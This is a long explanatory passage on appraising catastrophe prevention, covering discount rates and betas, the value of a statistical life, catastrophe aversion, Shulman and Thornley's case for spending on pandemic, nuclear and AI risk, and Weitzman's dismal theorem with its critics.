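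Subtracting a flat 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free discount rate is a crude way to value protection. In the earlier example, consumption has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling by 30 per cent. A stockpile that saves £5 billion if the fall happens next year, and nothing otherwise, has an average benefit of £50 million. Since a pound is worth about 1.56 times as much in the disaster, the certainty equivalent is about £78 million. The lower discount rate adds less than £1 million to this benefit, which is one year away, and would add only about 10 per cent if it were 20 years away. The adjustment is smallest for protection whose benefits come soonest, although an imminent disaster would hurt as much as a distant one. For a large protective project, an appraiser can avoid the problem by listing the main outcomes, weighting the benefits in each by what a pound is worth there, and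 discounting the result at the risk-free rate.

Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for the most complex projects, which means comparing people's wellbeing over time with and without the project. A discount rate is designed to value small additions to an economy whose path is already given. A project that alters the growth rate changes that path, and so changes how much an extra pound is worth in each future year. They also recommend welfare analysis for benefits more than 125 years away, where tiny errors in the discount rate compound into very large errors in value.

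HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) adopted a new approach to discounting in its edition updated on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in his Budget. The university also reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and agreed to review the rate every five years. The 3 per cent rate is therefore in force, but the status of the 1.5 per cent rate remains unclear, so an appraiser should check the updated guidance before using that rate.

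### What the old catastrophe term confused

The "L" in the old British formula was 1 per cent from 2003, but its official meaning kept changing. In 2003 it was the chance of an event devastating enough to eliminate a project's returns or radically change them. Examples ranged from technical obsolescence to major wars. By 2018 it also included a small premium for benefits that rise with income.

The sources for its value of 1 per cent were just as mixed. Freeman and Groom traced the figure to four earlier works, three of which used the risk that an individual dies. One of those three used Britain's average death rate in 1975, which was 1.18 per cent. The fourth work used the perceived chance that humanity would end within a century. An individual's death does not stop a reservoir from supplying water to everyone else, so death rates are poor evidence for how often public benefits disappear.

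The reviewers considered three kinds of risk separately. The chance that new technology makes the project useless lowers its average benefit, so it belongs in the forecast of benefits. A project that tends to do well when the economy does well needs a risk premium. The risk of a disaster that strikes all of society affects the risk-free rate, but a single positive number can't represent it because the direction of the effect depends on whether anyone survives. The rate should fall if people would survive but be much poorer, since saving for them is worth more, and rise if nobody would be alive to use the savings.

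An allowance for catastrophe treats the danger as fixed, so even a correct one does not measure the value of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose some event has a background chance of 1 per cent a year of destroying a project's benefits for good. The chance that they still exist after 20 years is about 82 per cent, so an appraiser can reasonably mark down a £100 million benefit due then to £82 million before any other discounting.

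A flood barrier that cuts the yearly chance of losing £10 billion of homes and factories from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent has an expected benefit of £50 million a year, which the appraiser must count. Adding 1 percentage point to the discount rate for catastrophe does not count that benefit, and it makes the barrier look worse because it discounts its later benefits more heavily. An appraiser who thinks the discount rate already covers catastrophe may therefore leave out the main reason for building the barrier.

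The old guidance's separate 1.5 per cent discount rate for health could also cause confusion. It was based on the argument that a healthy year does not lose value as people grow wealthier. Because it did not depend on whether a project provided its benefits in bad times, the low rate does not show that a new hospital wing acts as social insurance. Freeman and Groom recommended replacing the separate rate by converting health gains into money each year and applying the common rate.

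### What other governments charge for risk

National rates differ widely, partly because governments assume different betas for public work. Requiring public projects to earn the average private return in effect gives them the same beta as private business, while using the government's own borrowing rate gives them a beta of zero. The table uses the official documents that Freeman and Groom reviewed.

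| Country | Discount rate or premium | Treatment of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7%, with tests at 3% and 10% | Public projects priced like average private investment |
| Canada | 7% | Much the same |
| Norway | 4% | Risk-free rate of 2.5–3%, with a beta close to 0.5 |
| Netherlands | 2.8% on average | Risk-free rate of zero, plus a 2.8% premium |
| Germany | 1.2% before subtracting inflation | No premium |
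| United States, 2003 rules | 3% and 7% | No premium at 3%, private-sector risk at 7% |
| United States, 2023 rules | Premium of 1.1% | Beta of 0.45; certainty equivalents preferred |

Similar rates can come from different reasoning. The Dutch premium is based on what households earn on all their assets, including their homes, while the Norwegian one is based on the riskiness of a typical transport project. Norway replaced project-specific rates with a common one. France has done the opposite since 2013, using a formula that adds a risk premium in proportion to each project's beta.

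In the United States, agencies appraise regulations under the budget office's Circular A-4. Under the 2023 version, agencies were to convert risky benefits into certainty equivalents where they could. A January 2025 executive order directed the office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one, which brought back the discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The 2003 version attributes the gap between the rates mainly to taxes on capital, and Freeman and Groom share Nordhaus's objection that this overlooks risk. A regulator who reports results at both rates is therefore showing the project's value if it has no economy-wide risk and if it has as much as a typical business. Even the lower rate may be too high for a pandemic programme.

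### One rate or many

The main argument for a single discount rate is that departments want their projects approved, so they would argue for low betas. If the average public project has a beta of 0.45 and a premium of 1 per cent, each unit of beta adds about 2.2 percentage points to the rate. An official who argued a project's beta down from 0.45 to 0.2 would raise the present value of £100 million due in 20 years from £55.4 million to £61.6 million. The Treasury would struggle to prove the lower beta wrong, because most public services have no market price and few have long records of measured benefits.

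The British reviewers gave weight to how little good evidence they found on the betas of British public projects. They also noted that betas predict returns in financial markets less well than theory suggests, and that departments abroad used official beta schedules inconsistently, even departments that would have gained from a lower rate. Estimating a beta is seldom worthwhile for a small project. On a £2 million road junction, it could cost more than any improvement in the decision would be worth.

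A single rate, however, also assumes that every project has the same beta. With the same 2.2 points per unit of beta, a project with a beta of 1 should have a rate of about 4.2 per cent, and one with a beta of zero should have 2 per cent. An appraiser who uses 3 per cent for both overvalues a benefit 20 years away by about 26 per cent for the first project and undervalues it by about 18 per cent for the second. Repeated across many projects, these errors shift money from projects that help in recessions to projects that fail in them, which leaves the country with a poorer choice of projects and a riskier economy.

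Gollier estimated the loss from such errors using a model in which investors choose among many projects with different average returns and betas. He included rare disasters and calibrated the model to match observed interest rates, share returns and growth. Using one discount rate for every project, instead of matching each project's rate to its beta, caused a loss equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of about 15 to 45 per cent, depending on the rate used.

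These figures overstate the harm from a finance ministry's rule, because the model applies the single rate to investment across the whole economy, and public projects are only a small part of that. Gollier does argue that many companies make the same mistake by applying their average cost of capital to every project. The uncertainty about disasters also carries over to these figures, because disasters account for much of the high risk premium per unit of beta. The result is better evidence that the error is harmful than of how much any country loses.

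Freeman and Groom accepted the theoretical case for project-specific rates but kept the single rate as the default. They would allow exceptions only where the evidence is good enough and the project large enough, or where the project clearly provides social insurance. Because the Treasury would grant the exceptions, a department could not simply choose its own beta. This limits manipulation but leaves moderate differences in beta uncorrected, so a cyclical transport scheme with a beta of 1 would usually still be discounted at 3 per cent. An appraiser can check whether this matters by repeating the calculation at 4.2 per cent, and does not need to settle the exact beta if the project still passes.

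## Value a risk of death that everyone faces together

The main benefit of pandemic preparedness is that fewer people die, so an appraiser needs a money value for a lower risk of death as well as a discount rate. Governments find out what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk and divide the payment by the size of the cut. The result is called the value of a statistical life, and it is not meant as a price for the life of a known person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million, because that is what they would pay together to save one life on average.

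Researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by inferring it from behaviour, such as the extra wages people accept for servicing nuclear reactors and the prices they pay for smoke alarms. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

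### Separate deaths and simultaneous deaths

A standard appraisal multiplies the expected number of deaths avoided by the value of a statistical life. The result is the same whether the deaths would come one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death this year. The risks may be independent, as with household accidents, or they may all come from a single event that would kill either everyone or no one.

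| | Independent deaths | Simultaneous deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Standard deviation of deaths | About 89 | About 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 999,999 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in a million |
| Value of removing the risk, at $10 million a life | $80 billion | $80 billion |

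If n people each face a risk p of death, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is √(np(1 − p)) when the deaths are independent and n√(p(1 − p)) when either everyone dies or no one does. The last row uses $10 million for everyone to keep the arithmetic simple, although people on low incomes would pay much less.

The value is the same in both columns because each person has the same chance of dying and so would pay the same $10. Pooling does not reduce the cost of independent risks of death as it does with money losses, because people cannot share a death among themselves.

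Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread around that number. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the narrower spread, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the wider one. A catastrophe-neutral person values the two risks equally, as standard appraisal does.

Both of the other attitudes can be sensible. The US President and Vice President fly separately. If each flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing, flying separately cuts the chance of losing both from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least one. The economist Thomas Schelling recommended that a family of four fly together if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, because each member's risk is the same either way and flying together almost eliminates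 the chance that some are left to mourn the others.

### Why equal risks can make a catastrophe more likely

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with aversion to catastrophes. Suppose Ann and Bob live near a chemical plant. One design gives Ann a 20 per cent risk of death and Bob none. Another gives each of them an independent 10 per cent risk. Both designs cause 0.2 expected deaths, but only the equal design could kill both people, with a probability of 1 per cent. It also raises the chance that nobody dies from 80 to 81 per cent, so equalising the risk widens the spread of deaths.

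Let H₁ be the harm of one death, H₂ the harm of two deaths together, m the expected number of deaths and P the chance that both people die. The chance of exactly one death is then m − 2P, which gives:

expected harm = (m − 2P) × H₁ + P × H₂ = m × H₁ + P × (H₂ − 2H₁)

Equalising two people's independent risks raises the probability that both die (P) but leaves the expected number of deaths (m) unchanged. Anyone who prefers the equal design must therefore think two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. A catastrophe-averse person thinks they are more than twice as bad, so nobody can consistently be catastrophe-averse and prefer the equal design.

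Rheinberger and Treich point out that the theorem assumes individual risks are independent. If a coin toss decided whether Ann or Bob died, they would have equal risks but could never die together. In the example of 8 billion people, everyone's risk is already equal in both columns, so Keeney's result does not show which is worse. The remaining conflict is between avoiding a catastrophe and avoiding unequal outcomes, in which some people die and others live. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) makes the same distinction between a fair process and a fair result.

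### The main positions, tested on two people

Three versions of one hazard separate the positions. Each causes exactly one expected death:

- Shared fate: a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die.
- Drawn lots: a coin toss decides which of them dies.
- Fixed victim: Bob dies and Ann lives, however the coin lands.

| What the planner cares about | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Total expected wellbeing, as in standard appraisal | All three tie |
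| Equal chances | Shared fate and drawn lots tie, fixed victim is worst |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Drawn lots and fixed victim tie, shared fate is worst |
| Equal outcomes | Shared fate is best, the other two tie |

Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, studied six principles of fairness for a society of two and worked out which of them a planner can hold together. He also thought that diversifying a social risk would be especially "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake", in words quoted by Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*

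Bommier and Zuber derived a rule that allows for catastrophe aversion from three axioms:

- Restricted Pareto. If people's risks are independent and everyone prefers one plan for themselves, the planner must prefer it too. If Ann and Bob each toss their own coin and both would like better odds, the planner must agree. The axiom places no such limit on the planner when one coin decides both fates.
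- Independence of the utilities of the dead. The wellbeing of people who have already died must not affect the choice. Whether Ann and Bob's grandmother had a happy life is irrelevant to which hazard they should face.
- Anonymity. When outcomes are certain, it makes no difference who gets which. Ann living and Bob dying is as good as the reverse.

For two people with wellbeing a and b, the rule values an outcome at a + b − εab, where ε is positive for a catastrophe-averse planner and zero under standard appraisal. If life counts as 1, death as 0 and ε is 0.5, one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5. A shared fate, in which both live or both die with equal chance, is therefore worth 0.75 on average, while drawing lots so that exactly one dies is worth 1.

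This planner may choose an option that everyone likes less. Suppose the shared hazard became slightly safer, with a 51 per cent chance that both live. Ann and Bob would both prefer it to drawn lots, which give each of them a 50 per cent chance of living. The planner would still choose drawn lots, because the safer shared hazard is worth only 0.765. Bommier and Zuber report that if the planner must always respect unanimous preferences, their axioms allow only the standard sum. They also mention the awkward case of a catastrophe-averse planner who would rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than give the last two generations an even chance of existing.

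Catastrophe aversion also raises the rate at which the planner discounts the future. In Bommier and Zuber's model, if the world has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year and the index of catastrophe aversion is 1 per cent, the discount rate is about 1.1 per cent. The planner spends more on people alive now because it most wants to avoid a history in which only a few people ever live and they go without for the sake of later generations who never exist. Like the old British catastrophe term, this higher rate does not measure the value of preventing extinction.

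Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, rejects catastrophe aversion. His axioms are easiest to test with wellbeing scores that already reflect people's own dislike of risk:

- Dominance. If one plan turns out better however the coin lands, the planner must choose it. Suppose a toss would give 10 to Ann or Bob and 0 to the other, while a safe plan gives each of them 4. A planner who thinks 4 each is better than 10 and 0 must choose the safe plan, even though the toss gives each person an average of 5.
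- Pareto for equal risk. If everyone is sure to share the same fate, the planner must respect what they all want. If the toss gives both people 10 or both 0, each averages 5, so the planner must choose it over a certain 4.
- Pareto for no risk. If outcomes are certain and everyone is better off under one plan, the planner must choose it.

Together these axioms require the planner to find, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average those levels across outcomes. One way to find the level is to average the square roots of people's wellbeing and square the result. If one of two people survives, the outcome is then as good as both having 0.25, so drawing lots is worth 0.25 and a shared fate is worth 0.5.

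The axiom of Pareto for equal risk rules out strong catastrophe aversion. Fleurbaey defends the axiom by comparing people who share one fate to a single person taking a risk. He thinks catastrophe aversion seems attractive only because people worry that a disaster for one generation could prevent later ones from existing. Once the appraiser counts those generations among the people affected, Fleurbaey sees no reason for a separate aversion to catastrophe.

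Fleurbaey's approach can be hard to apply because a planner may have to know how well off the dead were before choosing for the living. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that removing this requirement leaves either the standard sum or a multiplicative formula like Bommier and Zuber's.

In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) shows that aversion to catastrophe and aversion to unequal outcomes can balance exactly. Three people face contaminated food. In the first case there is a 1-in-3 chance that all of them die, and in the second exactly one of them dies, chosen at random. Average wellbeing is 2/3 in both. A planner moderately averse to catastrophe values the first case at 4/9 and the second at 2/3, while a planner equally averse to unequal outcomes values the first at 2/3 and the second at 4/9. Bovens suggests that catastrophe may matter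 more when the worst outcome is death, and inequality more when it is a crippling medical bill.

Neutrality is therefore a reasonable default for an appraiser. A neutral appraiser gives no weight to either concern, but never overrules a preference that everyone shares.

### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the surveys that asked people to choose between risks to life as if they were planners. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, 3 show aversion and 3 are mixed. The table gives some of the main survey designs.

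| Choice | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One certain death among 100 people, or an independent 1-in-100 risk for each | 118 | 100 accepted the certain death |
| A later repeat of that choice | 53 | 42 preferred the separate risks |
| Share a scarce serum among 100 islanders, or give it all to 50 of them | 53 | 52 shared it equally |
| 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident, or the same number in separate accidents | 222 | 20% thought one accident worse, 67% thought separate accidents worse |
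| Avoid accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths, or a 10 per cent chance of one with 10 deaths | 22 senior French officials | Strong catastrophe aversion |

The first result comes from *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982). The repeat gave the opposite answer, so neither is a sound basis for policy. The serum result probably reflects a preference for fairness. Sharing the serum gave every islander a 10 per cent risk of death, while concentrating it gave half of them a 5 per cent risk and the other half 15 per cent. The standard deviation of deaths is 3.00 if the serum is shared and 2.96 if it is concentrated, so respondents could choose equal treatment without accepting a noticeably larger catastrophe.

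Wording also has a large effect on people's choices. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, respondents choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. When respondents read how many people would die, 78 per cent chose a one-third chance that nobody would die over 400 certain deaths. When respondents read the same outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain result. James Druckman later gave both descriptions together, and 43 per cent chose the certain result.

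The type of hazard matters too. In a survey about nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, people were averse to many deaths occurring in one accident, but Rheinberger found that people accepted this in a survey about road accidents with one to six deaths. His estimates imply that an accident with ten times as many deaths counts only about seven times as much. The same formula would count 8 billion deaths as about 210 million, which shows that extrapolating from road accidents to extinction is unwise. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and all the choices were hypothetical.

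Some European regulators build catastrophe aversion into their limits on industrial accidents. They plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths and draw a line that no plant may cross. Under a strict version, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, whereas a neutral regulator would require it to be ten times rarer. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory.

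### Three reasons to give extinction extra weight

**Aversion to large losses.** A person may think that 8 billion deaths at once are worse than 8 billion separate deaths, even if nothing else differs. Standard appraisal can include this view only if it changes what people will pay to reduce their own risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have set a precedent by recommending a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

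In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner valued each life at $28 million, a figure he had raised to reflect the horror of extinction. For 12 billion people in 2100, the total was $336 quadrillion. At $10 million a life it would be $120 quadrillion, so more than half of his total comes from the higher value per life. An appraiser would need evidence for that higher value. Such totals are useful only when multiplied by a small probability, because what people pay to avoid small risks does not show what they would pay to avoid certain death.

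A disaster that strikes everyone at once can kill more people because it leaves no outside helpers or institutions to respond. Suppose ten towns each have 1,000 people injured in an earthquake. If the earthquakes happen in different years, hospitals elsewhere can help, and 50 people die in each town, or 500 in total. If they happen on the same day, no help comes, and 300 die in each town, or 3,000 in total. Standard appraisal can count all 2,500 extra deaths because the shared timing raises the expected number of deaths, not just the spread.

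This effect could be very large in a global catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities could lower temperatures and rainfall enough to kill most crops. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia, though other researchers doubt that the effect on the climate would be so severe. Rheinberger and Treich add that courts would probably stop working after a large asteroid impact, so survivors could not rely on the law or on insurance.

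The loss of helpers matters most in disasters that leave survivors, because only survivors can be helped. It affects the risk of extinction mainly by making a partial collapse more likely to become total. The appraiser should include this effect in the probability of extinction and not add a separate premium for it.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Standard appraisal has no direct way to count this loss, because people who never exist cannot pay to avoid it. But it can count what people alive today would pay for the sake of future generations, which Shulman and Thornley call altruistic willingness to pay. They note that the US Department of Justice has counted what non-disabled people would pay to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users.

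How much people would pay probably depends on how much they have thought about the question. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent among those asked to suppose that future lives would be much better than present ones.

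The result of an appraisal can depend mostly on the direct weight it gives future generations. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) compares climate policies that change the chance of early extinction. That chance influenced the preferred policy more than climate damage did, and valuing larger populations usually favoured more ambitious action. If Fleurbaey is right that concern for later generations explains the appeal of catastrophe aversion, an appraiser who adds one premium for catastrophe and another for future generations counts the same loss twice.

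### Whether ordinary appraisal already justifies more prevention

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI disaster, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent for the century, or 1.85 per cent for a decade. After allowing for survivors and for deaths from other causes, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

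They then propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With cautious assumptions, the calculation is:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population below 9 billion, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
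2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate. With those assumptions, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The calculation includes no premium for catastrophe, so it would give the same result if the programme saved 181,500 people from separate accidents.

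Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for leaving future generations aside. Many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those generations never existed. A government that accepted this would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not support that.

They also think that little would be lost, because the best ways to prevent extinction already pass an ordinary appraisal and measures added later achieve less. Suppose a lab-made pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The combined risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts this risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network has already halved the second chance, the same research cuts the risk by only a quarter of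 a percentage point. The main exception is refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild, because these protect few people alive today. Even so, if each American would pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

The programme's effect is the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley argue for the 0.1-point cut rather than estimating it from data. They say that among the many possible worlds consistent with the evidence, the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. Under the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.062 points, or 1 in 1,600, so it is not worth its cost if the true effect is less than about 62% of what they assume.

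The probabilities of catastrophe are also disputed, and they affect how plausible that cut is. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85 per cent risk. If the risk were a tenth as large, as a sceptic might think, and the programme still removed a twentieth of it, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, well below the cost. Under the more generous assumptions, the benefit would still be about $800 billion, twice the cost. The AI estimate matters most, since leaving it out lowers the risk for the century from 17 to about 8 per cent.

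Another objection is that health services often pay much less to save a life than transport departments do. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At the older American threshold of $50,000, it would be $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. They reply that the older figure was never based on sound principles and has not kept up with inflation or incomes.

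A programme can also pass as a whole while containing parts that should fail. The detection network accounts for about $122 billion of the itemised costs, so under the cautious assumptions it would have to cut the risk by about 0.019 points to justify its cost. An appraiser should test each large part separately.

For pandemics, the argument can use past events instead of forecasts of unprecedented ones. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic happens about once a century, the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost less than that, so they could pass a cost-benefit test even if they prevented no global catastrophes.

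## Check whether the loss is too large for ordinary methods

Multiplying a change in risk by the value of a statistical life works only when the change is small. At $10 million a life, this method implies that a person would pay $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk of death, but few people have $5 million.

Economists call a change marginal if it is too small to alter how much an extra dollar is worth to the people it affects. A project is marginal if it leaves each person about as rich and safe as before, even if the disaster it addresses is terrible. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years and cut their risk of death by a fraction of a percentage point. Both changes are marginal, so ordinary methods work. Those methods fail for a project that would cost a tenth of national consumption or change everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage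 points.

### Give survival a value

To value a large change, the appraiser needs a formula for wellbeing that covers both consumption and being alive. A simple one is:

u(c) = 6 + ln c

Here c is yearly consumption as a multiple of its present level, ln is the natural logarithm, and death counts as zero. At present consumption, c is 1 and ln c is zero, so a year of life is worth 6 units. A 1 per cent rise in consumption adds about 0.01 units, so a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that studies typically value a statistical life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and they use 6.

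Suppose a person faces a risk p of dying now, and could remove it by giving up a share s of consumption for good.

1. If the person does not pay, average wellbeing is (1 − p) × 6.
2. If the person pays, wellbeing is 6 + ln(1 − s).
3. The two are equal when ln(1 − s) = −6p, so the most the person would give up is s = 1 − exp(−6p), where exp reverses the logarithm.

The ordinary rule gives 6p instead. The table compares the two and also shows the permanent rise in consumption that would persuade the same person to accept the risk.

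| Risk of death | Ordinary rule | Share given up to remove the risk | Extra consumption needed to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | About 40,000% |

The ordinary rule overstates the payment by 3 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent, and by a third at a risk of 10 per cent. Above a risk of 1 in 6, it gives a payment larger than everything the person has. The last column shows the compensation, which applies when a government imposes a risk instead of removing one. For small risks the appraiser can ignore this distinction, but at 10 per cent the compensation is twice the payment.

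The results also depend on the value given to survival. If this value is 3 instead of 6, a person would give up 3 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 per cent risk. If it is 10, they would give up 9.5 per cent.

People already in great danger would pay more for the same reduction in their risk of death. Cutting that risk from 1 per cent to zero is worth 5.8 per cent of consumption, while cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent is worth 11 per cent. Someone who may well die has less reason to hold on to money, because they can enjoy it only if they survive. An appraiser therefore cannot take a value measured among people at low risk and apply it unchanged to people at high risk.

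Losses of money can also be non-marginal. A certain and permanent 30 per cent fall in consumption lowers wellbeing by 0.357, as much as a 5.9 per cent risk of death does. An appraiser who valued each lost dollar at what a dollar is worth to people before the fall would treat the loss as equivalent to only a 5 per cent risk of death.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The formula above limits how bad an outcome can be, since nothing is worse than losing a life worth 6. The most famous warning about large losses comes from a model without such a limit, which Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the dismal theorem. The argument runs as follows:

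1. Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, so people must estimate its width from a limited number of observations.
2. A few of the widths that fit the data are very large. Averaging over all of them produces a curve with a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme fall shrinks relatively slowly as the fall gets bigger.
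3. At a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of present consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth.
4. To find the expected worth of an extra dollar in the future, multiply its worth in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. With a fat tail, the worth rises faster than the probability falls, so the sum grows without limit.
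5. People today would then give up any amount they could to have one more certain dollar in the future, and cost-benefit analysis has no finite answer.

The table illustrates step 4 at a relative risk aversion of 2. The probability of a fall of size y in the logarithm of consumption is proportional to exp(−y²/2) for the thin tail and 1/y⁴ for the fat tail.

| Consumption left | Worth of an extra dollar | Worth × probability, thin tail | Worth × probability, fat tail |
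|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 55 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.08 | 35 |
| 0.005% | 485 million | Practically zero | 49,000 |

An appraiser can ignore the thin tail beyond some point and lose almost nothing, but the outcomes left out of the fat tail always matter more than those included. More data makes the fat tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem.

Weitzman applied this to climate change. He used 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release to estimate a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures unbelievably crude, and argued that their crudeness made the danger more serious because so little evidence rules out the worst cases.

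### What the critics replied

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) objects to assuming that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might wipe out all consumption, even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. But real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

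He also pointed out that the theorem does not compare policies. An infinite expected loss does not mean that any particular policy has an infinite benefit. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, the loss from them would be the same with or without a programme, so they should not affect the choice between programmes.

Nordhaus then looked for evidence of fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified model, the chance that less than a fraction c of output remains is proportional to c to the power k, so a lower k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is infinite only if relative risk aversion exceeds 1 + k. He estimated k at about 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 per cent. Taking k as 3, he concluded that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he thought was higher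 than people normally show.

This evidence has three weaknesses. First, for falls of more than 70 per cent, the same data gave a k of about 2.4, which lowers the threshold for risk aversion to 3.4. Martin and Pindyck put the usual range in finance and macroeconomics at 2 to 5, so the condition could hold. Second, the data cover only collapses in single countries, which happened while most of the world kept producing and trading. Third, Nordhaus assumed a fat tail for consumption itself, whereas Weitzman assumed one for the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's assumption makes the expected worth of a dollar infinite at any positive level of risk aversion.

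Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued, in reply to similar claims, that even a firm limit on warming would not limit the harm, because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2011) responds by capping the value of an extra dollar. The expected value is then finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose one danger has a 1 per cent chance of reducing people's consumption to a tenth of its present level. A second has a 0.5 per cent chance of the same loss, plus a 0.01 per cent chance of reducing consumption to a thousandth. With a risk aversion of 2 and no cap, the extreme outcome makes the second danger count about 100 times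 as much as the first. If the value of an extra dollar is capped at 100 times its present level, the second danger counts about half as much as the first.

A finite value for survival is a cap of this kind. With u(c) = 6 + ln c, life is worse than death if consumption falls below about a quarter of 1 per cent of its present level. At that level, an extra dollar is worth about 400 times as much as today. With this cap, the amount worth paying to remove a risk of extinction shrinks with its probability. Removing a 1-in-10-billion chance is worth about 60 cents for every billion dollars of consumption.

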